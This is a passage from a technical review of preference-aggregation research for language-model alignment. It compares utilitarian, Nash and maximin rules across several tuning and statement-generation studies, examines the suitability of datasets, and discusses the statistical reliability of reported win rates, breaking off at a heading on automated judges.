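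For maximin, Xiong and Singh compared their projection method with MaxMin-RLHF, the algorithm of Chakraborty and colleagues. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the projection method reached average rewards of 0.034 and 0.497, against −0.135 and 0.393 for MaxMin-RLHF. On harmlessness and humor, it reached 1.097 and 1.297, against 1.530 and 1.146. The projection method has the higher minimum in the first pair and the lower minimum in the second, although Xiong and Singh claim better performance overall. In each pair, the model with the higher minimum also has the higher average, so these results compare two ways of optimizing and provide little evidence of how the rules differ.

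### The two-group test

Xiong and Singh also describe groups, but theirs all share the same reward functions for harmlessness, helpfulness and humor, and differ in how they weight and combine them. Each group has its own target set. The developer can look for a model close to the overlap of all the sets, which the paper calls consensus, or minimize a combination of the model's distances from each set. This combination is an average of squared distances when the exponent $q$ is 1. As $q$ grows, the group farthest from its target counts more, and the rule moves toward maximin. The experiments tested only the consensus approach.

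One of the two groups used the $p = 0.5$ formula with varying weights, and the other required a minimum level for each objective. The comparison model was a variant of MaxMin-RLHF tuned on the lowest of three numbers: the rewards for the two objectives and the first group's weighted average of the square roots of those rewards. The table gives the distance from the overlap of the two target sets.

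| First group's weights | Helpfulness: projection | Helpfulness: maximin variant | Humor: projection | Humor: maximin variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.230 | 1.073 | 0.408 | 0.992 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.052 | 0.123 | 0.577 | 1.171 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.261 | 0.708 | 0.429 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.067 | 0.204 | 0.619 | 1.342 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.184 | 0.121 | 0.406 | 0.208 |

On helpfulness, the projection method is closer to the target at four of the five weightings and farther away at (0.9, 0.1). On humor, it is closer at three.

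The helpfulness test effectively has only one group. The second group requires both rewards to be at least 0, but the first group's target set already excludes negative rewards, so any model that satisfies the first group also satisfies the second. This explains why the projection method's scores here match its single-group scores to within 0.001.

The maximin variant also barely takes the first group into account. If the lower of the two rewards is between 0 and 1, its square root is at least as large as the reward, so the weighted average of square roots can't be the lowest of the three numbers. A negative reward is lower still. For nearly all such answers, the variant is plain maximin over harmlessness and helpfulness, whatever the weights. Its five runs therefore had nearly the same training objective, yet their distances range from 0.121 to 1.073.

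The changing target cannot explain this range. A model 0.123 away from the target at (0.3, 0.7) would be at most about 0.42 away at (0.1, 0.9), so the run with a distance of 1.073 must have produced very different rewards. Xiong and Singh call the variant unstable. The largest gap in the table, 0.230 against 1.073, is thus better evidence of a failed training run than of a weakness in the maximin rule.

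The variant also takes the minimum for each answer instead of using averages over answers, and this alone can change the result. Xiong and Singh report only the distance to the overlap, so readers can't tell which group gained or lost.

### Countries as groups

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compares averaging and a minimum rule in the same tuning procedure. It uses federated learning, in which participants help train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. Each group is a country in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. The surveys contain 2,554 multiple-choice questions and the share of each country's respondents who chose each option.

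The server holds the language model, Gemma-2-2B. For each question, the model either assigns a probability to every option or ranks the options. Each country has a small predictor, trained on its answers to real surveys, that estimates how its population would respond. It compares the language model's output with this estimate, not with the survey answers themselves, and returns only a score. The server combines the countries' scores into one reward and uses PPO to update the model.

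Srewa and colleagues tested four ways of combining the scores: the average, the minimum, the maximum and an adaptive rule of their own. The average is the utilitarian rule with equal weight for each country, and the minimum is maximin applied to each question separately. The maximum rewards the model for pleasing whichever country likes the answer best. The adaptive rule keeps a record $h_g$ of how well the model has served each country and gives country $g$ a weight proportional to

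$$\exp\!\left(\frac{1-h_g}{0.1}\right).$$

A country whose record is 0.1 lower than another's gets about 2.7 times the other's weight. If the countries' scores are similar, the adaptive rule switches to the plain average.

Srewa and colleagues measure the similarity of the countries' scores with a fairness index. For each question, they divide the standard deviation of the scores by their mean to get $v$, then calculate $1/(1+v^2)$. The index is 1 when all countries have the same score, even if that score is very low. Two countries with scores of 0.2 and 0.4 get an index of 0.90, while scores of 0.7 and 0.9 get 0.98, although the gap is the same.

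Some of the measures are distances, for which higher means worse, and for these the fairness index can rise as the model gets worse. For example, models tuned to match each country's exact ranking had a fairness index of 0.96 to 0.98 on KL divergence, while models tuned on cosine similarity had an index of 0.89 to 0.91, although their answers were closer to the countries' distributions.

The adaptive rule switches to averaging when the index reaches 0.9. With cosine similarity as the reward, the index was 0.99 for the tuned models and 0.97 even before PPO, so the adaptive rule would have averaged nearly all the time. Consistent with this, both rules give an average rank correlation with the countries of 0.28 and a worst-country correlation of 0.19. Srewa and colleagues still recommend the adaptive rule with this reward or with Wasserstein distance, another measure on which the index is close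 to 1.

The rules differ more when the model ranks the options. The table scores how well these rankings matched the countries' own. With four options, a model earns 0.4 for getting the first position right, 0.3 for the second, 0.2 for the third and 0.1 for the fourth. The columns show three rewards used in tuning: Kendall's tau (a rank correlation), the same position score (which the paper calls a Borda reward), and a binary reward for an exact match. Each cell gives the average over countries, then the worst country's score.

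| Combination rule | Kendall reward | Position reward | Exact-match reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.48 / 0.40 | 0.58 / 0.47 | 0.53 / 0.44 |
| Minimum | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.49 / 0.41 |
| Maximum | 0.53 / 0.44 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.54 / 0.44 |
| Adaptive | 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.61 / 0.45 | 0.53 / 0.42 |

Before PPO, the model had an average score of 0.50 and a worst-country score of 0.41. The minimum rule has the lowest average in every column and the lowest worst-country score in two of them. With the Kendall and exact-match rewards, it doesn't raise the worst-country score above 0.41. With the position reward, the adaptive rule has the highest average, but the plain-average rule has a higher worst-country score.

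In their discussion, Srewa and colleagues say the adaptive rule has the best worst-group score in that setting, 0.61, but their results table lists 0.61 as the average over countries and 0.45 as the worst country's score. On this measure, the adaptive rule has the highest fairness index only with the position reward, while the maximum rule has the highest with the other two rewards.

The minimum rule probably did poorly partly because it discards most of the information in the scores. Under the exact-match reward, the minimum is 1 only if the model's ranking matches every country's. With many countries, at least one will disagree with almost any ranking, so on most questions the model gets a reward of 0 whatever it does. The worst-served country can also change from question to question, so raising the minimum on each question may not help the country with the lowest average.

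The minimum rule did somewhat better when the model assigned probabilities instead of ranking the options. With four of the six tuning rewards, it gave the worst-scoring country a higher rank correlation than averaging did. For two of those four, KL divergence and Wasserstein distance, the published formulas define the reward as a distance. A minimum over distances would select the best-served country, and the paper doesn't specify whether the sign is reversed first. With cosine similarity and the position reward, which don't have this ambiguity, the worst-scoring country's correlation was 0.02 higher than under averaging.

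Srewa and colleagues report only the average score and the worst country's score, without error margins, so differences of 0.01 to 0.03 could easily be due to chance. They also acknowledge that the survey may be an easy case because the countries' answers are fairly compatible.

*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, extends the work to a second set of opinion questions and three small models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-0.6B). A revised adaptive rule improved the worst group's score over averaging by 28% in the best case, and it had higher overall scores than the minimum rule in most configurations. The paper again compares averaging, the minimum and an adaptive rule, but not Nash.

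### Nash lotteries and egalitarian statements

Blair and Larson (2026) do use the Nash rule in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*. They have a language model write a statement that reflects several people's opinions, and use the aggregation rule to steer which tokens it produces. They don't tune the model's weights, so their results concern the choice of an output rather than the training of a model.

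Blair and Larson represent each person with a language model prompted with that person's opinion. They use the probability that this model assigns to a statement as the person's utility. They first allow the system to choose a lottery, which produces different statements with different probabilities. They select the lottery that maximizes the product of the people's expected utilities.

Suppose two people want statement A and one wants statement B, and each values their preferred statement at 1 and the other at 0. The utilitarian rule always produces A, Nash produces A two thirds of the time, and maximin produces it half the time. Blair and Larson judge lotteries by whether any coalition has grounds to object, meaning that its members could do better by controlling a share of the probability proportional to their number. The lone supporter of B has grounds to object to the utilitarian choice,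 because a third of the probability would give that person a utility of 1/3 instead of 0. The two supporters of A have grounds to object to the maximin lottery, because two thirds of the probability would give each of them 2/3 instead of 1/2. No coalition has grounds to object to the Nash lottery, and earlier theorems establish that this is true in every case.

Blair and Larson checked this on an artificial tree of 81 possible texts, with three choices at each of four steps. As the simulated people's preferences became more polarized, coalitions could gain more by rejecting the utilitarian choice. A lottery that gave every text the same probability also became easier to reject, but the Nash lottery did not. Nash is proven to satisfy this criterion, so the result confirms that the calculation works but is not independent evidence in Nash's favor. The test did not include maximin.

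Computing the lottery requires the utility of every possible statement, which is feasible for 81 texts but not for ordinary prose. Blair and Larson suggest reducing the number of statements by making the system choose among blocks of several tokens. They prove that this can lose an arbitrarily large share of the achievable Nash product if it removes the statements that everybody likes.

The experiment on single statements switches to the maximin rule and searches for the text whose lowest probability under any person's model is as high as possible. It used three issues from the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts group statements from written opinions and refines them through critiques and votes. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the statements and represented the people. The score is the highest perplexity that any person's model assigns to the statement, so lower is better. A perplexity of 3 means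 that, on average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens.

| Method | Worst-off person's perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search, keeping the four best partial texts | 2.87 |
| Search four tokens ahead | 4.18 |
| Best of four complete statements | 6.35 |
| Habermas Machine procedure, run with prompts | 9.67 |
| Original Habermas Machine | 15.69 |

Beam search uses this perplexity to decide which partial texts to keep, so its lead is unsurprising. The original Habermas Machine's statements came from a different model with 70 billion parameters, which Blair and Larson note may explain its high perplexity. More importantly, every method in the table that uses a welfare rule uses maximin, so the results don't test whether maximin serves the worst-off person better than Nash would. They do show that searching during writing beats choosing among finished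 drafts.

Blair and Larson also checked whether these probabilities reflect what people think. They used data from 42 participants who had written their opinions on abortion and rated five statements. The correlation between the model's scores and the ratings rose as the model received more of each person's opinion, but Blair and Larson describe it as still somewhat low when the model had the whole text.

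This study also shows that whether a rule is utilitarian or Nash depends on the scale used to measure utility. For single statements, Blair and Larson measure utility by the logarithm of the probability. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so a utilitarian rule on the logarithmic scale is a Nash rule on the probability scale. Suppose one statement has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two people and another has 0.4 for both. The first has the higher average probability (0.5 against 0.4), but the second has the higher product (0.16 against 0.09) and therefore the higher average logarithm. Maximin chooses the second statement on either scale.

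### The missing three-way comparison

No published experiment appears to tune one language model under the utilitarian, Nash and maximin rules and report each group's win rate. The closest studies either leave out a rule or apply the rules to something other than tuning. *Balancing Act* (2024) uses all three to choose among reward functions that a language model has written for a resource-allocation problem. The "voters" are the clauses of an instruction, and each candidate function gets a score for each clause. Ding and colleagues compare an average with their inequality-averse rule, but only to decide whose labels to collect. Bakker and colleagues (2022) worked with real participants and used several welfare functions to rank finished statements.

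| Study | Utilitarian | Nash | Maximin | What the rule determines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Singh | As a fixed mixture | No | Yes | How to mix tuned models |
| Srewa and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | The reward in tuning |
| Blair and Larson, lottery | Yes | Yes | No | How often to produce each text |
| Blair and Larson, single statement | No | No | Yes | Which text to write |
| *Balancing Act* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Which reward function to use |
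| Ding and colleagues | Yes | No | Approximately | Whose labels to collect |

The federated procedure would need only a small change to fill the gap. The server already receives a separate score from each country and could multiply the scores instead of averaging them. However, the position and exact-match rewards are often 0, which would make the product 0, so the experimenter would have to add a constant or first average each country's score over many questions.

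Many preference datasets can't be used to compare aggregation rules because they have only one comparison per annotator. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) shows that this is not enough to determine which of two answers a more egalitarian rule should prefer, even in simple settings where the average can be approximated. For example, a model might please half the population on each of two prompts. If it pleases the same half both times, half the people have a value of 1 and the rest have 0. If it pleases one half on the first prompt and the other half on the second, everyone has 0.5. The average is 0.5 in both cases, but the product and the minimum are 0 in the first case and positive in the second. With one comparison per person, the two populations produce identical data. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the distribution of preference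 types, and a developer can then optimize any of the rules.

A useful comparison also needs groups whose preferences conflict, since the rules tend to agree when one model can satisfy every group. Tsoi and Dönmez (2026), in *Which Objectives Need a Dial?*, measured how often two objectives favor different answers to the same prompt. In HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings, helpfulness and correctness disagreed on only 2.7% of pairs, and tuning improved both at every weighting they tried. Helpfulness and brevity disagreed on 77.4%, and with the longer training limit no weighting improved both. An experimenter could calculate the disagreement rate for each pair of groups before tuning.

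Objectives that rarely disagree in the data can still be hard to improve together. In UltraFeedback, whose ratings come from GPT-4, helpfulness disagreed with honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following on fewer than 20% of pairs, yet no weighting improved both objectives. Tsoi and Dönmez trace much of this apparent conflict to long, repetitive answers. When they limited repetition, the scores for both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15.

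None of these studies includes leximin, and no experiment appears to have tuned a language model with it. It would matter in the federated results, where the maximum and adaptive rules both give the worst country 0.45 with the position reward. Leximin would try to break this tie by comparing the second-worst countries, whose scores the paper does not report. Ties should be even more common on single questions, because with four options the position score can only be a multiple of 0.1.

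PPO needs a single number as its reward, so a developer would have to convert leximin's ordering into one. One way is to sort the countries' scores from lowest to highest and add them with steeply falling weights. With scores in steps of 0.1, each weight has to be less than an eleventh of the one before it, so that a gain for a worse-off country outweighs any losses for better-off ones. The tenth country's weight is then less than a billionth of the first, so in practice only the few lowest scores would influence training.

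## Experiments that use preferences collected from real people

Bakker and colleagues (2022) applied welfare functions to real people's opinions in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, which predates most of the tuning experiments described so far. Participants wrote their views on moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A 70-billion-parameter language model then drafted statements meant to win the approval of everyone in a group, and the participants rated each draft's quality and how much they agreed with it.

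The researchers applied the welfare function only at the last step. They trained a reward model to predict how much each participant would like a given draft, then used the welfare function to combine the group's predictions into a score for ranking the drafts. They considered welfare functions ranging from the average to the minimum. The function affects how finished drafts are ranked but doesn't change the language model's weights, so it can't help a dissatisfied participant if none of the drafts would please that person.

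Participants preferred the system's statements to those of prompted language models more than 70% of the time, and to the best opinions written by people more than 65% of the time. The system also beat a fine-tuned model without the ranking step. This last comparison shows that predicting each person's approval helps, but it doesn't compare welfare functions. In another test, the researchers silently left some members' opinions out of the process, and those members were more likely to dissent from the statement.

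The Nash rule's result also depends on the zero point when people supply the ratings. Suppose four people rate one draft 7, 7, 7 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, and all four rate another draft 5. The first draft has the higher average, and the second has the higher minimum. The first also has the higher product, 686 to 625, so the Nash rule selects it. If the questionnaire had labeled the same seven boxes 0 to 6, the products would be 216 and 256, and the Nash rule would select the second draft.

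### Worst-group tuning on survey answers

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies a worst-group objective during tuning itself and tests it on survey answers from five countries. The method, GRPO, builds on DPO, so it needs no separate reward model for each group. It is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm with the same initials.

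DPO raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, let

$$h_\pi = \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

This is how far tuning has moved the model toward the preferred answer, compared with the starting model. The loss on the comparison is $-\log\sigma(\beta h_\pi)$, which shrinks as $h_\pi$ grows. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over all comparisons. Ramesh and colleagues instead compute the average loss $\mathcal{L}_g$ on each group's comparisons and minimize the largest:

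$$\min_\pi \max_g \mathcal{L}_g(\pi).$$

The algorithm treats this as a game between the language model and a set of group weights. Each round has three steps:

1. It draws a comparison at random from the full dataset, so larger groups come up more often.
2. It computes the model's loss on that comparison and multiplies the group's weight by $\exp(\eta \cdot \text{loss} \cdot N/N_g)$, where $\eta$ is a step size, $N$ is the total number of comparisons and $N_g$ is the group's number. It then rescales all the weights so that they sum to one.
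3. It updates the model on the comparison, multiplying the size of the update by the group's new weight and by $N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ compensates for small groups being drawn less often. If two groups start with equal weights and their losses stay at 0.9 and 0.5, a step size of 0.1 raises the first group's weight to roughly 60% after 10 rounds and 88% after 50. The weights depend on accumulated loss, so a group that fell behind early keeps extra weight for a while after it has caught up. MaxMin-RLHF instead bases each update entirely on the group with the lowest current score.

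Ramesh and colleagues first ran simulations with two artificial groups and 300 comparisons. They compared their worst-group method with ordinary tuning and with a version that gives every group equal total weight. When the groups differed only in size, split 20/80, equal weighting achieved most of the improvement, and in one set-up it matched the worst-group method exactly for one of the two loss functions tested. The worst-group method had a clearer advantage when one group's preferences were also harder to learn. They note as a limitation that it offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and about equally difficult.

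The survey data came from GlobalOpinionQA, which, like the data in the federated comparison, gives each country's distribution of answers. Ramesh and colleagues used 572 questions for Nigeria, 570 for Egypt, 376 for India, 309 for China and 712 for Japan. They treated the most common choice in a country as the preferred answer and another option, drawn at random, as the rejected one. The model, Gemma-2B, had to produce only the letter of an option. The researchers first trained it to imitate the most common choices, then tuned it on the preferences with identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed value of $h_\pi$ instead of pushing it ever higher.

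Over five training runs, the worst-group version had a lower loss and higher accuracy (the share of answer pairs the model puts in the right order) than ordinary IPO for the worst-performing country. The gap between the best and worst countries also narrowed. The paper presents these results as plots. The test sets were small, with a tenth of each country's questions (about 31 for China and 71 for Japan), so one question changes China's accuracy by about three percentage points.

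The algorithm gave extra weight to the second and fifth groups, which already had the lowest accuracy before preference tuning. If the numbering follows the paper's list of countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan supplied the most questions. China and India supplied the fewest and were among the better-served groups, so the worst-off groups in this experiment were not the statistical minorities.

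The countries also didn't have to compromise, because every prompt began with "Opinion of people in" and the country's name, so the model could give Nigeria and Japan different answers. A model with enough capacity could learn each country's best answer separately, and all three rules would favor that result. In practice, the countries share a small model's limited capacity and training time, and the experiment shows that reweighting can redistribute these between them. It doesn't show how a rule divides losses when everyone gets the same answer.

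### Worst-group loss and worst-group value

A rule that minimizes the largest group training loss can favor a different group from a rule that maximizes the lowest group value, because a group's loss and its value are different quantities.

Before tuning, the model is identical to the starting model, so $h_\pi$ is zero for every comparison. Every group's DPO loss is then $\log 2$, or about 0.69, however well the starting model serves that group. IPO also gives every group the same initial loss. With the settings in the survey experiment, this was 2,500 for every country, even though the starting model ordered answers less accurately for two of the countries than for the others. The loss measures progress from the starting point on the recorded comparisons, not the quality of the model's own answers.

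Inconsistent choices also raise the loss. If a group's annotators pick the same answer 95% of the time, even a model that predicts that rate exactly has a DPO loss of about 0.20. If they pick it 60% of the time, the lowest possible loss is about 0.67. A worst-group algorithm would keep giving the second group more weight even after both losses had reached their minimum. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people who split 60/40 are nearly indifferent between the answers, so they have little to gain from the extra weight.

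In one set-up simulated by Ramesh and colleagues, the worst-group version of IPO had a lower worst-group loss on held-out comparisons than ordinary IPO, but a higher worst-group reward error. Reward error is the reward a group loses when the model's top-ranked action differs from the best one. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the result to overfitting. The worst-group version of DPO had the lowest worst-group reward error in the same set-up, so the two measures don't always conflict.

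The survey experiment's training data record only which option was most common in each country, so they omit how much the country has at stake on each question. Suppose a country's respondents split 40%, 35% and 25% over three options on one question and 90%, 5% and 5% on another. If the group's value is the share of respondents who agree with the model's answer, choosing the second option instead of the first lowers that share by 5 percentage points on the first question and 85 on the second, but the two errors are indistinguishable in the training data.

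The paper also proposes minimizing a mixture of the average and the largest group loss, because minimizing only the largest group loss can hurt average performance. The mixture compromises between two aggregation rules, but it still aggregates losses.

### Aggregation rules and individual annotators

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, combined a theory of aggregation with data from individual human annotators, though they did not test their aggregation rules on conflicts between those annotators. For $N$ people with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_N$, their family of rules is

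$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the average, and as $\alpha$ falls toward minus infinity, it becomes the minimum. Park and colleagues call the second limit leximin-based, but the formula gives the plain minimum, with no way to break ties. Adding the same constant to everyone's reward never changes the choice, though it can in the isoelastic family. Changing the scale of the rewards can change the choice. The product of raw rewards does not belong to this family. Park and colleagues discuss Nash bargaining but say they left it out because it was not in their initial draft.

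Their first experiment used comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They took the five workers who had labeled the most comparisons and sampled 5,373 from each for training and 1,238 for validation. They compared a single pooled reward model with one that had a separate output for each worker and one that sorted the workers into two clusters. They measured how often each reward model gave the higher score to the summary the worker had chosen.

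With LLaMA3 8B, the personalized and clustered reward models were both significantly more accurate than the pooled one (p < 0.006, over three runs), provided that training could also adjust the upper layers of the language model. All three rules first require learning whose preferences are whose, and this result supports that step with data from real annotators. The five workers were all prolific labelers doing the same task, and they contributed equal amounts of data, so the experiment had no statistical minority. It also did not use the reward models to tune a language model.

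The second experiment did apply the aggregation rules, at $\alpha = -\infty$, $-1$, 0, 1 and $\infty$, but to rewards for the accuracy, coverage and coherence of a summary. Although human raters supplied the scores, the rules resolved trade-offs between these qualities instead of disagreements between people. Maximin has a different justification in that setting. A fluent summary that gets the facts wrong may be useless to every reader, which is a reason to care about the lowest score even when all readers have the same preferences. Park and colleagues report sample outputs from these runs that illustrate the rules but do not measure how any person or group fared.

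The theory also covers annotators who misreport their preferences. Suppose each annotator reports a pair of probabilities for how strongly they favor each of two answers. One person's honest report is 60/40, and everyone else's is 20/80. A maximin-style rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer, 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales the pair to 33/67. If the first person instead reports about 87/13, the lowest values become 0.2 and 0.13, and the rescaled result is the 60/40 that this person wanted.

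The trick works no matter how many people hold the opposing view. If the rule instead averaged the probabilities of ten annotators, honest reports would give a 24/76 split, and the same person could raise the first answer to at most 28%. So maximin can protect a lone dissenter but also let that person dictate the result. Park and colleagues propose charging annotators for the harm their reports cause others, and prove that honesty would then be each annotator's best strategy. Their experiments use ordinary labels, so they don't test whether annotators misreport their preferences in practice to sway the result.

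### Datasets that record who made each judgment

A stronger test of the rules would use human judgments labeled by annotator and tune one shared model under each rule. Anthropic's dialogue data are unsuitable because they contain no explicit demographic or subgroup labels. PRISM is a better candidate. *MixDPO* (2026) describes it as having more than 1,500 annotators with demographic details and value profiles, and conversations that include controversial and value-related topics. The paper also uses Community Alignment, a preference dataset that spans several languages and cultural contexts, and compares DPO with a variant designed to account for how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Both methods learn preferences, so the comparison doesn't show how welfare rules differ.

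*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) compares people's welfare under different procedures on four datasets, including Community Alignment. The procedures include RLHF and uniform random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences, so nobody has a reason to lie. Random dictatorship produced the smallest spread in welfare between people. At higher values of one of the model's parameters, RLHF had the second-smallest spread, though it was much larger.

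As with the fairness index in the federated comparison, a small spread doesn't mean that the worst-off person does well. Random dictatorship is also not one of the three rules studied here. The paper is still useful because it examines how each person's participation affects each other person's welfare, using a sample of 100 people from Community Alignment. This analysis can locate losses that would not show up in a group average.

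DICES is a dataset of safety judgments in which many people rate the same answer. *SimBench* (2025) describes a version with 990 conversations between people and a chatbot, rated by 173 people balanced by gender and between the United States and India. Raters judged whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe, and each question received about 72 responses on average. The dataset records each rater's country, age, gender and education. In PRISM, participants each hold their own conversations, so two groups can appear to disagree because they asked about different things.

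DICES collects judgments of a single final reply per conversation. A researcher could use these judgments to train a safety reward model for each group, but on their own they don't show which of several replies to the same conversation each group would choose.

*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) describes an image-safety dataset that divides its raters into two gender, five ethnic and three age categories, which allow up to 30 combinations. The groups have nearly equal numbers of raters, which makes them easier to compare, but an experimenter who wanted to study a statistical minority would have to discard some of the data. According to the paper, open safety datasets with such detailed feedback are not readily available.

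### Do demographic groups disagree enough?

The three rules can pick different models only if the groups rank the candidates differently. Suppose raters in one country approve of 70% of model A's answers and 60% of model B's, while raters in a second country approve of 60% and 50%. The second country's raters are stricter, but both groups prefer A, so all three rules pick A. A difference in average ratings between groups is therefore weak evidence that the choice of rule matters.

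Strictness can still affect the result when rankings differ slightly. If strict raters approve of 40% of A's answers and 42% of B's, while lenient raters approve of 90% and 70%, maximin chooses B, which raises the strict group's approval by 2 points and lowers the lenient group's by 20. The strict raters effectively decide the outcome, and we can't tell from the data whether they are worse served or just less willing to approve.

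The size of the disagreement also limits how much a change of rule can help the worst-off group. Suppose two equally weighted groups' values differ by at most $d$ for every candidate. Each candidate's lowest value is then at most $d/2$ below its average. Since the utilitarian choice has the highest average, its lowest value is at most $d/2$ below that of the maximin choice. The same limit holds for the Nash choice, because a geometric mean is never above the average or below the minimum. So if two groups' approval rates differ by at most 10 percentage points for every candidate, replacing the utilitarian rule with maximin can raise the worst-off group's approval by at most 5 points. With $M$ equally weighted groups, the limit is $d(M-1)/M$, which approaches $d$ as $M$ grows.

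Because of the bound, the gap in group values is the most useful number to measure, but it is hard to estimate from small samples. If DICES's 72 responses per question divide evenly between the two countries, the gap observed on one reply has a margin of error of up to about 23 percentage points. Averaging over many replies reduces this margin, but the number of distinct raters still limits how well the results represent a country.

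Finer groups make the problem worse, as Wu and Bodhwani (2026) point out in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works. Splitting the 72 responses by country, gender and, say, three age brackets would give twelve groups of six. If the true approval rate for a reply were 70% in every group, the lowest of the twelve observed rates would still average about 39%. Maximin would then favor whichever group had the unluckiest sample. Coarse groups, on the other hand, can hide real differences. Wu and Bodhwani give a hypothetical case in which 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group prefer an option. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall 50%.

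Some of what looks like disagreement between people is inconsistency within a person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found 44 cases in PRISM in which an annotator scored an identical answer from the same model to the same prompt on different occasions, and the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. The researchers searched for differences of at least 15 points, so these cases show that large differences occur but not how often. Any measure of disagreement between groups needs to be compared with how much each person's own ratings vary.

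Brodkey and colleagues used people's ratings of four coffees to measure how much value groups lose when their preferences differ. They simulated one comparison per person from some of the ratings and kept others to evaluate the results. They compared Nash learning from human feedback, which gives everyone the same mixture of options, with a method that can serve each group differently. For each group, they divided the value of its best fixed choice by the value it actually received. For the worst-off group, this ratio averaged 1.28 under the shared policy, meaning the group got about 78% of the value of its best fixed choice. When the policy could vary by group, the ratio averaged 1.08, or about 93% of that value.

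The difference suggests that the groups disagreed enough for sharing one policy to leave at least one of them worse off. But the researchers chose the groups partly using correlations between membership and preferences, so other ways of dividing the same people might show smaller gaps. The shared policy also followed none of the three rules, despite the "Nash" in the method's name, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss a utilitarian, Nash or maximin policy would have avoided.

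Evidence about demographic groups and language models is more mixed. In Shirali and colleagues' electric-vehicle survey, political groups disagreed enough for average reward and Borda count to give different results, but countries' answers in the federated comparison were fairly compatible. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports only a "small but inconsistent improvement" in a language model's agreement with a demographic group's image-safety ratings when the model was told to represent that group.

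Even when groups differ substantially, most of the disagreement can be within them. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group prefer answer A to answer B. Group membership then accounts for only 4% of the variation in people's choices. Giving each group the answer most of its members prefer would satisfy 60% of each group. If both groups must be treated the same way, always giving A satisfies only 40% of the second group. Alternating equally between A and B would satisfy 50% of each group, and this ten-point gain for the second group is the most that maximin could achieve here.

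Groups defined by preferences, like Park and colleagues' clusters of workers, should show larger differences than groups defined by age or country, because clustering puts people who choose alike together. With such groups, the three rules are also more likely to select different models. An improvement for the worst-off cluster would not necessarily help the worst-off demographic group, whose members may be spread across several clusters.

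## How reliable the reported win rates and scores are

Most reported differences between methods are a few percentage points of win rate or a few hundredths of a reward unit. The experiments use small sets of prompts, and language models or formulas usually do the scoring instead of people. Several of these differences could be due to chance, and some reverse when methods are compared by win rate instead of average reward.

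### How much 50 prompts can show

A win rate $p$ measured on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is the typical size of its chance deviation from the true rate. With 50 prompts and a win rate near 50%, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points. It is 10 points for the difference between two such win rates, if they are independent, and 5.8 points for the average of three such differences.

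Chakraborty and colleagues compared maximin with pooled tuning on 50 prompts and three pairs of groups. The gains in the table are averages over the expert, informative and unfriendly groups, which were the minorities whenever the data were unbalanced.

| Maximin compared with | Average gain | Gain in standard errors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 10:1 | 11.8 points | 2.0 | 0.5 to 23.1 |
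| Pooled, 1:1 | 4.3 points | 0.7 | −7.0 to 15.6 |

The larger gain is of borderline statistical significance, and it includes the effect of giving maximin balanced data. The smaller gain, which isolates the effect of the tuning method, is compatible with no benefit.

These figures assume independent samples and no ties, but all the models answered the same 50 prompts, so an easy prompt probably helped both models in a comparison. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the average would fall to 4.1 points and the two gains would be 2.9 and 1.1 standard errors. But the three pairs of groups also shared those prompts, which makes their average less informative than three separate tests. Variation between training runs would add uncertainty.

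Some of the published rates can't come from 50 untied comparisons, which would give multiples of 2%. A rate of 57.78% matches 26 wins out of 45, but 55.85% doesn't match any whole number of wins out of 50 or fewer comparisons. The calculation must have involved ties, discarded verdicts or repeated rounds of judging. Repeated rounds would reduce noise in the judge's verdicts but wouldn't make the 50 prompts more representative.

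In a single unpaired comparison, a true gain of 4.3 points would equal two standard errors with about 1,100 prompts per model. An 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level would require about 2,100 prompts per model.

Small samples also bias the lowest group win rate downward, and this is the measure that matters most for maximin. If two groups both have a true win rate of 55%, the lower of their two measured rates on 50 prompts averages about 51%, because chance pushes one of them down. If the true rates are 45% and 60%, the lower measured rate averages 44.7%, since chance rarely changes their order. The model that serves both groups equally therefore loses about four points, while the unequal model loses almost none. An experimenter can avoid this bias by using half the prompts to identify the worst-off group and the other half to estimate its win rate.

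### Biases in automated judges

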